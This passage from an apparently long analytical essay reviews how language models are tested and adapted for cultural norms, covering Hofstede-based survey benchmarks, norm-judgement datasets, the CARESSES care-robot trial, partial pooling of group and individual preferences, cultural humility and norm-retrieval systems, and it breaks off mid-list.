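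Hofstede answered Ailon in the same journal in *Who Is the Fairest of Them All?* (2009). Magala also quotes Hofstede's collaborator Minkov, who denied that any culture is good or bad overall. He thought some cultures currently do better at economic growth, but their members are less happy. Biased wording can't show that a measurement is wrong, and the failed replications are much stronger evidence against the scores than Ailon's reading is.

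Ailon's criticism applies more directly to the labels. Describing a user's culture to a language model as "masculine" or "collectivist" brings in all the associations of those words, not just the answers to a few survey questions. The consultancy that publishes Hofstede's scores has renamed the masculinity dimension without changing the numbers, so a developer could change what a prompt implies about a country just by updating the label.

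Engineers can't wait for social scientists to agree, and leaving out every theory is also a choice. But they can check whether rival theories lead to different recommendations. Brown and Levinson, Ide and Leech could all accept *fukumarete imasen*, the polite Japanese statement that the fourth quarter is not included, so the assistant can send it before their dispute is settled. If only one theory supports using a hint, the developer shouldn't impose it on the user as a rule.

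## How cultural adaptation is tested and what the scores show

A developer who has written a rule for users in Japan needs to know whether it improves the assistant. A direct test would give people reports that are missing a quarter's figures and count how many correct the total after reading the assistant's message. Most published tests instead compare a language model's answers to a questionnaire with the answers of people from a particular country.

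### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers usually test cultural adaptation with the Values Survey Module (VSM). They ask a model the survey's 24 questions several times, score the answers as if they came from a sample of people, and compare the result with a country's published scores. This measures the model's default answers if it gets no other instructions. In cultural prompting, researchers first tell the model to answer as someone from a named country.

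In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as people from the United States, China and the Arab countries, with five runs per question. For each dimension, they checked whether the model put the three regions in the right order. A score of 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse, while random orders would average 0. GPT-4 averaged 0.11, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73. These averages are rough because they cover only three regions, but they give no clear evidence that any of the models could order the regions correctly.

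In December 2025, James Luther and Donald Brown published two larger studies, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* and *The American Ghost in the Machine*. Both studies define strong alignment with a country as a total distance of 90 or less, which is an average of at most 15 points per dimension.

| | *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* | *The American Ghost in the Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 8 |
| Countries | United States, China | China, France, India, Iran, Japan, United States |
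| Completed questionnaires per condition | 20 | 50 |
| Models closest to the United States by default, in English | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| Effect of cultural prompting in English | Total distance from China fell by 29.8% | Total distance fell for 7 of 8 models |

By default, DeepSeek's Chinese-made models were much closer to the United States than to China. In the second study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. Cultural prompting reduced the models' total distance from Japan by 19 per cent but increased their distance from France by 14 per cent. When they answered as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

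### Fifty runs are not fifty people

Luther and Brown treat each combination of model and prompt as a population. They used 20 and then 50 questionnaires to meet Hofstede's guidelines for human samples, and they set the models' randomness to the maximum to imitate the variety within a real country.

Hofstede's guidelines call for a minimum number of respondents because people differ. Fifty runs of one model vary because the software picks words at random, and with the randomness turned off, the fifty questionnaires would be almost identical. Repeated runs are a reasonable way to estimate a model's average answer more precisely, but they don't measure how Japanese people differ from one another.

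People's answers to different survey questions are also related, and Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, proposes checking whether a model's answers are related in the same way. Two common measures of the gap between models' and people's answers ignore these relations and agreed only weakly with each other. Results also changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether the researcher sampled several answers or took the most probable one.

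The distances also depend on which models are in the study, because Luther and Brown set the constants in Hofstede's formulas so that the models' own results centred on 50. Adding one unusual model can therefore change every other model's distance from Japan. Between the first study and the second, DeepSeek-V3's default distance from the United States rose from 68.5 to 97.1, while that of its successor, V3.1, fell from 76.3 to 52.1. The number of runs also changed, so the constants may not explain the whole difference. Masoud and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the order of countries, which a shared constant can't affect.

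In the first study, Luther and Brown also changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. With this wording, the test measures a model's picture of the average person, which may be a stereotype.

### Grading a theory with its own scores

If a developer builds a system on Hofstede's scores and then measures its distance from those scores, a good result shows only that the system reproduces them, including any errors they contain.

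*CulturePark* (2024) comes close to this. It chose the constants to anchor its models' answers to Hofstede's data, measured the answers' distance from the same data, and took the short distances as a sign of "excellent cultural alignment". Even if no one deliberately trained a model on Hofstede's scores, they may be in its web training data, so it can match Japan's scores whether or not they describe Japanese people.

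The test also penalises a model when its answers differ from a bad score. Japan's masculinity score is 95, but the models in *The American Ghost in the Machine* consistently gave Japan a low one, even with cultural prompting. The test counts this as an error, although Minkov and Kaasa found no masculinity dimension outside IBM. Similarly, replacing the old American individualism score of 91 with the newer 60 could change a model's distance from the United States by up to 31 points, about a third of the limit for strong alignment.

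A low distance can also be an accident. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models answer the VSM as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The results for all the countries clustered near the middle of the scales. India looked best aligned, but only because its published scores are also near the middle. The researchers therefore calculated a ratio:

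ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries ÷ models' distance from the country

A program that ignored the country and always gave the average of the published scores would get 1. The models scored 1.99 for the United States and 1.03 for Japan, but below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, with a low of 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those 15, the program would have come closer to the published scores than the models did. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but any test that measures distance from a country's scores should include the same comparison.

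In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reject survey statistics altogether as a test of culture. They argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has little to do with the divisions that surveys record. In Portugal, for instance, people with very different levels of education love fado music. Their objection matters less for a norm module, which has to handle criticism and requests more often than music.

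### Wording, order and format

Even a sound benchmark is of little use if a model's answers change with the layout of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

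The researchers also tested whether prompting could make a model answer like people from a given country. On average, the models' answers differed from people's 6.1 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. After the researchers optimised the prompts using half of the human answers, the ratio was still 1.9. Germany's answers were closer to Japan's than the models' answers were.

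Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality when it had to choose between two options. Khan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a four-point scale. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, and the pattern disappeared.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested five models on questions from the World Values Survey in four formats: the usual multiple choice, multiple choice with the scale reversed, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and a fully open question. In one example, GPT-4o answered as a 52-year-old man from Berlin and rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. When GPT-4o answered in English as a man from Dhaka, it matched the survey on 8 of 10 questions in the usual format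 and 4 of 10 with the scales reversed.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer freely. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of instability. In English, with partial credit for near misses, the usual format gave the best match in 2 of the 15 combinations of model and country, which is not far below the 4 or so expected by chance with four formats. The Bengali results for Bangladesh are also doubtful, because most of them repeat the English results shifted by one column, apparently through a copying error.

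People's answers depend on wording and order too, and *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports similar biases in models. Survey researchers can reduce the problem by varying the order of the options and averaging the results. Khan and colleagues don't consider survey tests fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers commit to a design in advance and let others try to overturn the result. Without that commitment, a developer could try several formats and publish the one in which the assistant's answers look most Japanese.

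Instability can also make a model look worse than it is. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that a poor score may come from the prompt, the sampling settings or the difficulty of writing an answer instead of recognising one.

### Debate statements instead of a questionnaire

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) replaced the VSM with 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. It tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 from China. Each model considered the arguments on both sides of a statement and then agreed or disagreed with it. For example, the American models tended to agree that "unpaid internships should be banned", an answer that counts as low power distance, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

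This removes an artificial feature of the VSM test, which asks software to imagine its ideal boss. The prompt also doesn't name a country, and the researchers don't present repeated runs as a population. But they still convert every answer into a position on Hofstede's six dimensions and compare it with the published scores, so the test remains circular.

The conversion adds a new problem because the four models under test also decided which statements were relevant to each dimension and how to score agreement. Four people checked a sample and confirmed about 95 per cent of the relevance judgements. They agreed much less about the scores. For power distance, individualism and masculinity, two annotators differed by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Some statements are also only loosely linked to their dimensions. For example, the researchers treat a wish to keep Britain in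 the European Union as uncertainty avoidance, but a person could have another reason, such as wanting cheaper imports.

Negru and colleagues' main finding is that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, which seems to contradict Luther and Brown's results for DeepSeek. But this finding is based only on statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, so it leaves out their agreement, however extensive. When the researchers used every relevant statement, DeepSeek's power distance was low and close to that of the American models, consistent with Luther and Brown's results. Qwen was closer to China's published profile. With only two models from each country, differences between companies could easily be mistaken for differences between countries.

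### A country, a value or a rule

Agreement with debate statements still doesn't show whether a model can judge conduct. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, tested this with 2,633 short descriptions of social situations, based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The description never mentions a country, so the answer depends on what else the model receives:

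- the country ("India")
- the country and an abstract value ("respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene")
- an explicit norm ("avoid eating food with your left hand")

| Who answered | Country | Country and value | Explicit norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 59% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| People | – | 92% | 96% |

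Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 33 per cent. Adding the value raised accuracy by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the country and value with the norm raised it by a further 23 to 26 points for three of the models, but by only 6 for GPT-3.5.

These results are evidence against using abstract dimensions to guide conduct, and they probably understate the problem. The researchers derived each value from the norm in question, so "cleanliness and hygiene" strongly hints that the way Sarah eats matters, while a country's power distance score gives no such hint.

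People given only a country and a value scored 92 per cent, but this is limited support for abstract values because they came from the countries concerned (India, China and South Korea) and already knew the customs. The value may have reminded them which custom applied, but it couldn't have taught it to them. The sample was also small, with 12 situations per country. Testing a value without a country would show more clearly what the value contributes.

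The comparison somewhat favours explicit norms over values, because an explicit norm nearly states the answer and turns the task into reading comprehension. Even with the explicit norm, the five best models often applied norms that had nothing to do with the situation. They recognised only 42 per cent of the neutral cases, while people recognised 98 per cent. A norm module with the same fault would enforce rules where none applies.

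All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so these accuracies are a poor guide to current systems. A newer model may have learned more customs and score much higher when given only a country's name. That would narrow the gap between the columns, but the improvement would come from those particular customs, not from the abstract value.

### Norms in a simulated town

An assistant can answer questions about norms correctly and still break them while working on a task. In *LIVECULTUREBENCH* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model plays one resident of a simulated town from seven in the morning to ten at night. The resident has errands to complete in places such as an office, a hospital and a restaurant. Each place has its own norms, which also depend on the resident's nationality. Other characters tempt the resident to break these norms, and another language model judges every step.

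The strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.76 for following norms when the other characters shared one culture and 0.51 when they came from seven. Its score for completing errands fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.85. Qwen3-14B dropped from 0.52 to 0.15 on norms but only from 0.73 to 0.69 on errands. The decline was uneven, and some models did better with seven cultures than with five or six.

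Pham and colleagues conclude that models willingly sacrifice cultural appropriateness to complete tasks, but their prompts make this hard to establish. The instructions to the tested model omit the norms and state that it needn't be polite all the time. A model may therefore break a norm because it doesn't know the norm, not because it puts the task first. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the simulation with a norm module that supplies the norms.

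The benchmark does not use Hofstede's dimensions, so it avoids testing the theory against its own scores. But it still assigns norms by nationality. The town's population is based on the Melbourne census, and a Greek resident has to follow the norms recorded for Greeks even after decades in Australia.

The researchers also compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 200 examples for each of its five tasks. The judge had the most trouble identifying norm violations. Measured against the human labels, about 12% of the violations it reported were false alarms, and it missed about 9% of the actual violations. It did better at judging whether a remark made sense in the conversation. With these error rates, the judge can show that one system breaks norms far more often than another, but it can't reliably distinguish systems that differ by only two or three points.

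The researchers used conformal prediction to estimate when the judge is trustworthy. The judge produces several judgements of the same step, and the method keeps a set large enough to include at least one correct judgement with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. On the test examples, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit. A set that contains both "violated" and "not violated" meets the guarantee but doesn't show which is correct, so a developer could send those cases to a person. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, so a judge calibrated on restaurant manners may not be reliable for business emails.

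### Shuffled scores

None of these tests shows whether a country's scores help a system that uses them. DyCAC performed worse when Dai and colleagues removed its cultural inference, but doing so removed the country names, the scores and the user's style together. Some of the benefit may have come from prompting the model to take the user into account at all.

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. For a norm module, the placebo is a set of wrong scores in the same format. A researcher could run the same conversations with several versions:

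| Version | What the system receives for a user in Japan |
|---|---|
| Real scores | "Japan" and Japan's six scores |
| Shuffled scores | "Japan" and another country's six scores |
| Average scores | "Japan" and the average of all countries |
| Name only | "Japan" and no scores |
| Real scores, no name | Japan's six scores without "Japan" |
| Shuffled scores, no name | Another country's six scores without "Japan" |

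The theory's scores did not improve the results if shuffled scores work as well as real ones. If the name "Japan" alone works just as well, the model is probably relying on what it learned about Japan in training, and the developer can delete the table.

Shuffling the scores could make results worse even if the theory is wrong. A model that reads "Japan" beside an individualism score of 91 may write a worse reply because the prompt contradicts what it has learned. The versions without a country name avoid this conflict, so comparing them with each other is the cleanest test of the scores.

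One shuffle could do well or badly by luck, so the researcher should repeat the shuffle. If the real scores made no difference, they would beat all of 19 random shuffles only 1 time in 20.

The measure of success must not come from Hofstede, because shuffling the scores would almost certainly move a system further from Japan's published profile even if that profile were meaningless. For the faulty report, the researcher could count how many users correct the total before it goes to the client, and ask them how they felt about the message.

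Some shuffles would not change any directive. DyCAC classes both Japan's and the United States' power distance scores as "medium", so swapping them has no effect on the directive. A test full of such swaps would make the real scores look useless because the system would receive the same instructions either way. The researcher should therefore compare only conversations in which the shuffle changed at least one directive.

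## Using group data as a first guess that the user can overrule

Even if Japan's real scores outperform the shuffled ones, a developer would still have to decide how long the assistant should rely on them. Under a fixed rule, the assistant relies on them permanently. The smallest fix is to keep the group data but let evidence about the user gradually replace it.

### A weight that shrinks

The standard statistical method for this is partial pooling, which starts from the group average and moves towards the individual as evidence about that person accumulates. Suppose people within a country differ in how plainly they like to hear about mistakes, with variance t, and each observation of a user carries random noise with variance s. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate after n observations is:

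estimate = w × country average + (1 − w) × average of the user's observations

w = s ÷ (s + n × t)

If 20 per cent of all variation lies between countries, which is generous for values, t is 0.8 of a total variance of 1. Suppose a single message is equally noisy, so that s is also 0.8:

| Observations of the user | Weight on the country average, partial pooling | Weight in a fixed table | Weight in a blend with λ = 0.5 | Reduction in typical error from knowing the country |
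|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 11 per cent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 per cent |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 per cent |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 per cent |

The last column compares partial pooling with a system that starts from the worldwide average and learns from the same messages. After four messages, knowing the user's country adds almost nothing.

Suppose that, on a scale of plainness where 0 is the worldwide average, the country average is −0.5 and the user's messages average 1. The estimate is 0.25 after one message, 0.7 after four and 0.85 after nine. A fixed table would stay at −0.5. In DyCAC, λ doesn't depend on the number of messages, so if λ were 0.5, half of the profile would still come from country averages after the ninth message, although the system can change which countries it averages.

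The right weight depends on how informative the messages are. "Thanks, will check" is weak evidence of how someone likes to hear criticism. If s were 3.2, the country average would keep a weight of 0.8 after one message and 0.5 after four. The right weight also depends on how much people in the country differ, which the published scores don't show, so a developer would have to estimate t from users. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020) describes a similar system, which models each person as a population value plus a personal deviation and relies more on other users' data when users are alike.

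Partial pooling has a flaw if a developer applies it to everything the user writes. Suppose the user's first message includes "please just tell me what is wrong". If the system counts this as one ordinary observation, the country average keeps half the weight and the assistant may still hedge. The sentence is an instruction, so the system should set the country average's weight to zero when deciding whether to hedge, whatever the formula gives.

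### Robots that ask about tea

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried the same basic idea in robots for older people. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that bases its first behaviour on a person's cultural group and then adjusts it to that person's preferences. The team drew the robot's initial attitudes from Hofstede's scores and more specific information about each group.

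People tell the robot which culture they identify with, so it doesn't have to guess from a proxy. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes the robot's knowledge base, which has three layers. One holds topics from all the cultures it covers, so the robot can discuss coffee with an English person as well as tea. Another gives the probability that someone from a particular culture will like each topic, along with suitable sentences. The last records what the robot learns about one person. Experts in transcultural nursing helped set the initial probabilities, and the team also looked up habits on the internet.

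In a sample dialogue, the robot tells the fictional Mrs Smith, "I know that many English persons love tea. Do you?" She says yes, but mostly in the afternoon, and the robot then asks about milk. If she had said no, it would have lowered its estimate of her liking for tea. This is a much safer use of group data than a locale table, because the guess based on nationality only determines which question the robot asks.

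The project's engineers tested whether such guesses save time. They collected answers from 124 Italians and 35 Germans about 122 habits and attitudes, then simulated the order in which a robot would ask the questions. One version needed fewer than half as many questions as a random order to find half of a person's "yes" answers. However, the method also clearly beat a random order when it started with no nationality, or even with Japan as its main guess. Starting with the right nationality improved results for Italians but made little difference for Germans, many of whom lived in Italy. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning from the answers as they arrive. The method helped much more with questions about holidays than about sport.

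CARESSES still contained some stereotyping. In one scenario that guided its design, an elderly Japanese woman, Mrs Yamada, asks for a manual before trying a video call. The scenario's notes attribute this to Japan being "one of the most uncertainty avoiding countries on earth". But plenty of people anywhere would want instructions for an unfamiliar device, and the evidence for uncertainty avoidance as a cultural dimension is poor.

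### The trial in care homes

The team tested the finished system in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned in *The CARESSES study protocol* for 45 residents, including 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and 15 as Japanese. They had too little information to calculate the sample size they needed, and money, time and a shortage of robots limited the number.

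*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that 45 residents consented, but 10 dropped out before the tests began and 2 more withdrew after one or two sessions. Only 3 of the 33 who finished were Japanese. The trial had randomly assigned each resident to one of three groups. One group received a humanoid robot called Pepper with the full cultural system, another received the same robot with a limited version, and the third continued with their usual care. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

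| | Full system | Limited system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who finished | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Emotional wellbeing, before and after (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness, before and after (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence as residents saw it, after one and two weeks (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

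The difference in emotional wellbeing between the full system and usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but most of it came from a sharp fall among residents without a robot, some of whom may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get one. The result is also weak evidence because it was the only significant difference between these two groups across twelve outcomes, which included loneliness and physical health.

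The comparison between the two robots matters more for a norm module, and it showed no significant difference. The results closest to significance were p = 0.065 for overall mental health and p = 0.066 for emotional problems that limit daily activities. The first p-value is uncertain, because a table in the paper gives the same figure for the comparison with usual care.

The best test of the national defaults is residents' ratings of the robots after one week, before either version had begun to personalise. The full system scored little more than a point higher out of 28, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. In the second week, when both versions adapted to the individual, the limited system's rating rose slightly more.

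Even a clear win for the full system would have been hard to interpret, because the limited system had no information about the resident's culture, had a smaller knowledge base and didn't apply what it learned about one topic to related ones. It could also make odd guesses and, for example, ask an English resident about sumo wrestling, so it was hardly a neutral comparison. None of the groups had a robot that asked people what they liked before guessing.

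### Just asking

An assistant that checks reports could ask, "Should I list errors plainly or introduce them more gently?" The user's answer is much better evidence than a region setting, and it concerns the choice the assistant has to make. Users can also find and change a rule if it is a visible setting, but they can't object to the assistant softening its messages for Japan if they never learn that it does.

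The main weakness of settings is that many people never change them. In 2011 the usability specialist Jared Spool wrote that his team had collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 per cent had changed anything. That was an informal study of a word processor, and people may be quicker to correct an assistant that annoys them in conversation. But a developer can't assume that users who keep the default are happy with it. The assistant should therefore offer the choice when it first has an error to report instead of hiding it in a menu.

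Users would soon tire of being asked about every preference. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses population data to learn which preferences go together, so one answer also improves predictions about questions the system hasn't asked. For example, if people who want plain corrections usually want short explanations too, the assistant needn't ask about both. This is a better use of group data than guessing a user's preferences from their country, because it relies on how one person's preferences relate to each other.

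People don't always know what they want, and someone who asks for blunt criticism may dislike getting it. A setting they can reverse with one click deals with this fairly well.

### Cultural humility

People in health care have had a similar argument about whether staff should learn facts about groups or ask each patient. In one version of cultural competence, staff learn about their patients' cultures and customs. *Providing sexual and reproductive health services to migrants in Southern Sweden* reports the criticism that this overlooks how fluid culture is and reinforces stereotypes about minorities.

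In 1998 the American doctors Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García proposed cultural humility as an alternative. They wanted doctors to examine their own assumptions and learn about each patient's culture from the patient. *Becoming the student of the patient* quotes their advice "to say that they do not know when they truly do not know". An assistant can follow that advice by asking the user how to report an error. *Addressing culture within healthcare settings* lists two further parts of cultural humility, challenging imbalances of power and holding institutions accountable. These are duties for the company that runs the assistant, which could, for instance, publish its cultural defaults and give users a way to complain about them.

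There is little evidence that humility works better than competence. *Cultural Humility*, a proposal for training health professionals, repeats a claim that exploring a patient's context, values and beliefs leads to greater satisfaction and better health. Even if true, this doesn't show that a clinician who also knows something about the patient's group would do worse. *When in Rome…* notes complaints from several scholars that humility has no concrete definition, which makes it difficult to test.

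The two approaches are also less opposed than they sound. The review *Cultural Humility Training in Mental Health Service Provision* describes humility as part of the foundation for competence. Asking well also takes some knowledge, because a direct question can be awkward. In the CARESSES scenario, the robot tells Mrs Yamada that a video call is possible and watches her reaction, instead of asking directly whether she wants to call her family. Patients may also get tired of teaching every new doctor about their background, and users may feel the same about software.

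### Where the repair falls short

Partial pooling can't help before the user has done anything. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) calls this a cold start, when the system's estimate of a user's preferences comes entirely from its prior, the starting estimate. Someone who uses the assistant only once never gets past it. In another CARESSES scenario, the robot hugs Mrs Christou, a Greek Cypriot woman, before asking how she would like to be addressed. She hugs it back, but if a woman disliked the hug, correcting the robot afterwards wouldn't undo it. The more harm a wrong guess would do, the stronger the case for asking first. A wrong guess about the faulty report would do little harm, so the assistant can open with the polite but direct Japanese sentence.

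Correcting the first guess takes longest for people who are far from the average. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models with Factorization for Content-Based Recommendation* (2014) warns that a shared starting point can distort the profiles of users with unusual interests. The formula minimises the average error across users, and most of the remaining error falls on the people who differ most from their compatriots.

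Users may also adapt to the assistant, since people often adjust their style to the person they are talking to. A user who receives cushioned messages may start to write cushioned replies. Suppose the user whose own style is 1 always writes halfway between that style and the assistant's current estimate, which starts at the country average of −0.5. After four messages the estimate is only about 0.26, compared with 0.7 if the user had not adapted. The system would learn much too slowly, and many of the replies would seem to confirm its first guess. *Agentic-Priors* assumes that a user's choices are independent of one another once their preferences are known, and imitation breaks that kind of assumption. The assistant could probably learn more from whether the user deletes its apologies before forwarding a message than from the tone of the user's replies.

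More observations of a user don't help if the system is estimating a property that only countries have, as power distance may be. *The Effects of Cultural dimensions and Demographic Characteristics on E-learning Acceptance* (2016) avoids this problem by measuring cultural values with scales made for individuals. A norm module could avoid it more simply by estimating a concrete preference, such as whether the user wants corrections stated plainly or softened. The developer would then need each country's average for that preference, which Hofstede's tables don't contain. Until those data exist, the developer could start every user from the same default.

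Learning about users also reduces their privacy. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may store sensitive information about a person and their family, including names and where they live. An assistant for business documents needs far less. It can store "plain corrections" without recording why the user wants them, and it can delete its guess about the user's culture after a few messages, when the guess barely improves the estimate.

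## Taking norms from situations and communities

Knowing how people in this office correct each other would be enough for an assistant that has to report the missing quarter. It doesn't need a theory of how Japan differs from the United States. Developers can look for such norms in written records of customs, in people's reactions to the system, or in what people say when asked.

### Culture as something people do

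In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make the theoretical case for starting from situations. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create identities by interacting. In one example, two Latina students from rival gangs talk at an American high school. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia answers in English, telling Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because it isn't good enough. By fighting over whose Spanish is good enough, both confirm that Spanish is a mark of being Mexican. A table with a row for their ethnic group would leave out the rivalry and how the two students use Spanish in it.

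Zhou and colleagues also argue that collections of cultural facts taken from online discussions consist mainly of stereotypes. For example, people think of "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and hospitable. This image goes back to the city's immigrant working class, but many residents now work in health care and higher education. Posts about Pittsburghers therefore show what their writers believe, and the collections leave out habits that nobody comments on. A common belief about a custom can also be true, but a developer can't tell which beliefs are true by counting how often people repeat them.

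Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, criticises AI researchers for starting with definitions of culture such as Hofstede's. The title compares the way models favour a culture's most frequent expressions to the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and favours the likeliest output. Mwesigwa would ask "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", which for the assistant means asking whether the user's background makes any difference to a given message. Mwesigwa still accepts the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's argument that cultural universals exist, because people from different cultures could not otherwise communicate.

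Neither paper offers a finished design. For now, Zhou and colleagues recommend localisation, in which developers specify the application and its audience and adapt to both. In a health chatbot, for instance, users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality.

### Norms recorded for a setting

Cheng and colleagues describe each norm in six ways. The table applies their scheme to one of their own examples and to an invented rule for the user's accounting team:

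| Part of the entry | Canadian example | Accounting team |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Don't discuss wealth, relationships or politics uninvited | Put every error in the first line |
| Cultural context | Canada | One team |
| Situational context | Personal conversations | Messages about reports |
| Interactional context | Between people, and between a person and an AI | Both |
| Domain of conduct | Language | Language |
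| Mode of articulation | Description and instruction | Instruction |
| Basis of adherence | Informal | The team's agreement |

The third context is especially useful to a norm module because it removes customs that software cannot follow, such as when to arrive at a party. The labels need checking, however. One entry for Singapore is labelled "descriptive" even though it reads "One must always address the eldest in the household in a polite manner". A module that relied on this label would treat a demand as a report of what people do.

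Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm in NormAd's etiquette collection and used language models to find the relevant norms and detect violations. When the prompt named no country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms for an AI's own conduct in 23 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 5. These models are now old, and human experts have not yet validated the judgements.

An entry is useful only if the system finds it at the right moment. Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025), in *MINDS*, built a retrieval system called Norm-RAG for this:

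1. It splits a document about norms into passages on a single topic.
2. A language model describes each passage under four headings: the speaker's intention, the relationship between the speakers, the typical wording, and the conditions in which the norm applies.
3. The model describes the latest part of the conversation under the same headings.
4. The system scores the similarity under each heading and averages the four scores.
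5. A language model ranks the best passages, decides which type of norm is in play and judges whether the speaker has followed it.

Suppose a passage about correcting a colleague's work scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 for the faulty report, an average of 0.70. A passage about criticising a relative's cooking might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and only 0.3 for its conditions, an average of 0.725. The passage from the wrong setting scores higher overall because its similar wording makes up for the low score for conditions. The ranking in step 5 can correct this, but then the result depends on the language model's judgement.

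Sahu and colleagues report that Norm-RAG improves norm detection. They also recorded 31 conversations in which one person spoke English and the other Mandarin or Spanish, and had people label the norms in them. Violations were rare and mostly involved criticism or disagreement. The Mandarin conversations contained more persuasion and the Spanish ones more thanks, and the researchers take this as a sign of cultural difference. But one group had 16 conversations and the other 15, so the difference could equally well be due to what people happened to talk about.

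Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, train one language model to write the norms that apply to a situation and pass them to a second model, which writes the answer. The training data start from 610 norms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into scenes in which someone is about to act, follows the norm or breaks it, and the first model learned to recover the norm from the scene. One test used 483 questions from a benchmark called SafeWorld:

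| What the answering model received | Answers containing an expected norm | Average share of an answer's norm statements that were expected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Training norms found by keyword search | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Norms from the untrained norm writer | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from the trained norm writer | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the improvement in the first column came from having a second, larger model list norms at all. Training added 4 points in that column and 10 in the other. The advantage from training is uncertain, because when two people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained norm writer that had seen three examples did slightly better than the trained one on both measures.

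Giving a model irrelevant customs can lead to worse answers than giving it none. On another benchmark, CultureBank, keyword search reduced the share of answers containing an expected norm from 81.3 to 45.3 per cent.

A list of customs can easily become another stereotype table. The 610 norms in *NORMCRAFT* cover 124 countries and regions, about five each. They come from PACT, the framework that set customs against personal preferences, but *NORMCRAFT* uses only the statements that follow the custom. Answers also score higher on its measures for mentioning a custom, whether or not the user wanted to hear about it. In the paper's opening example, someone asks for advice about sunscreen and is also told about culturally appropriate clothing, which some users would appreciate and others would find presumptuous. A developer could reduce the danger by recording who reported each custom, when they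 reported it, and who disputes it, and by leaving out customs that don't affect the task.

### Norms learned from people's reactions

A system that learns from reactions needs no list of customs, at least in principle. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested this with small language models and simulated partners from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Suppose that the learner wants a second meeting with a Japanese partner, who cares how people hand over business cards. With the most successful type of memory, one learning loop would run as follows:

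1. The learner receives a goal and a setting. A larger model plays the partner and has the norm in its instructions.
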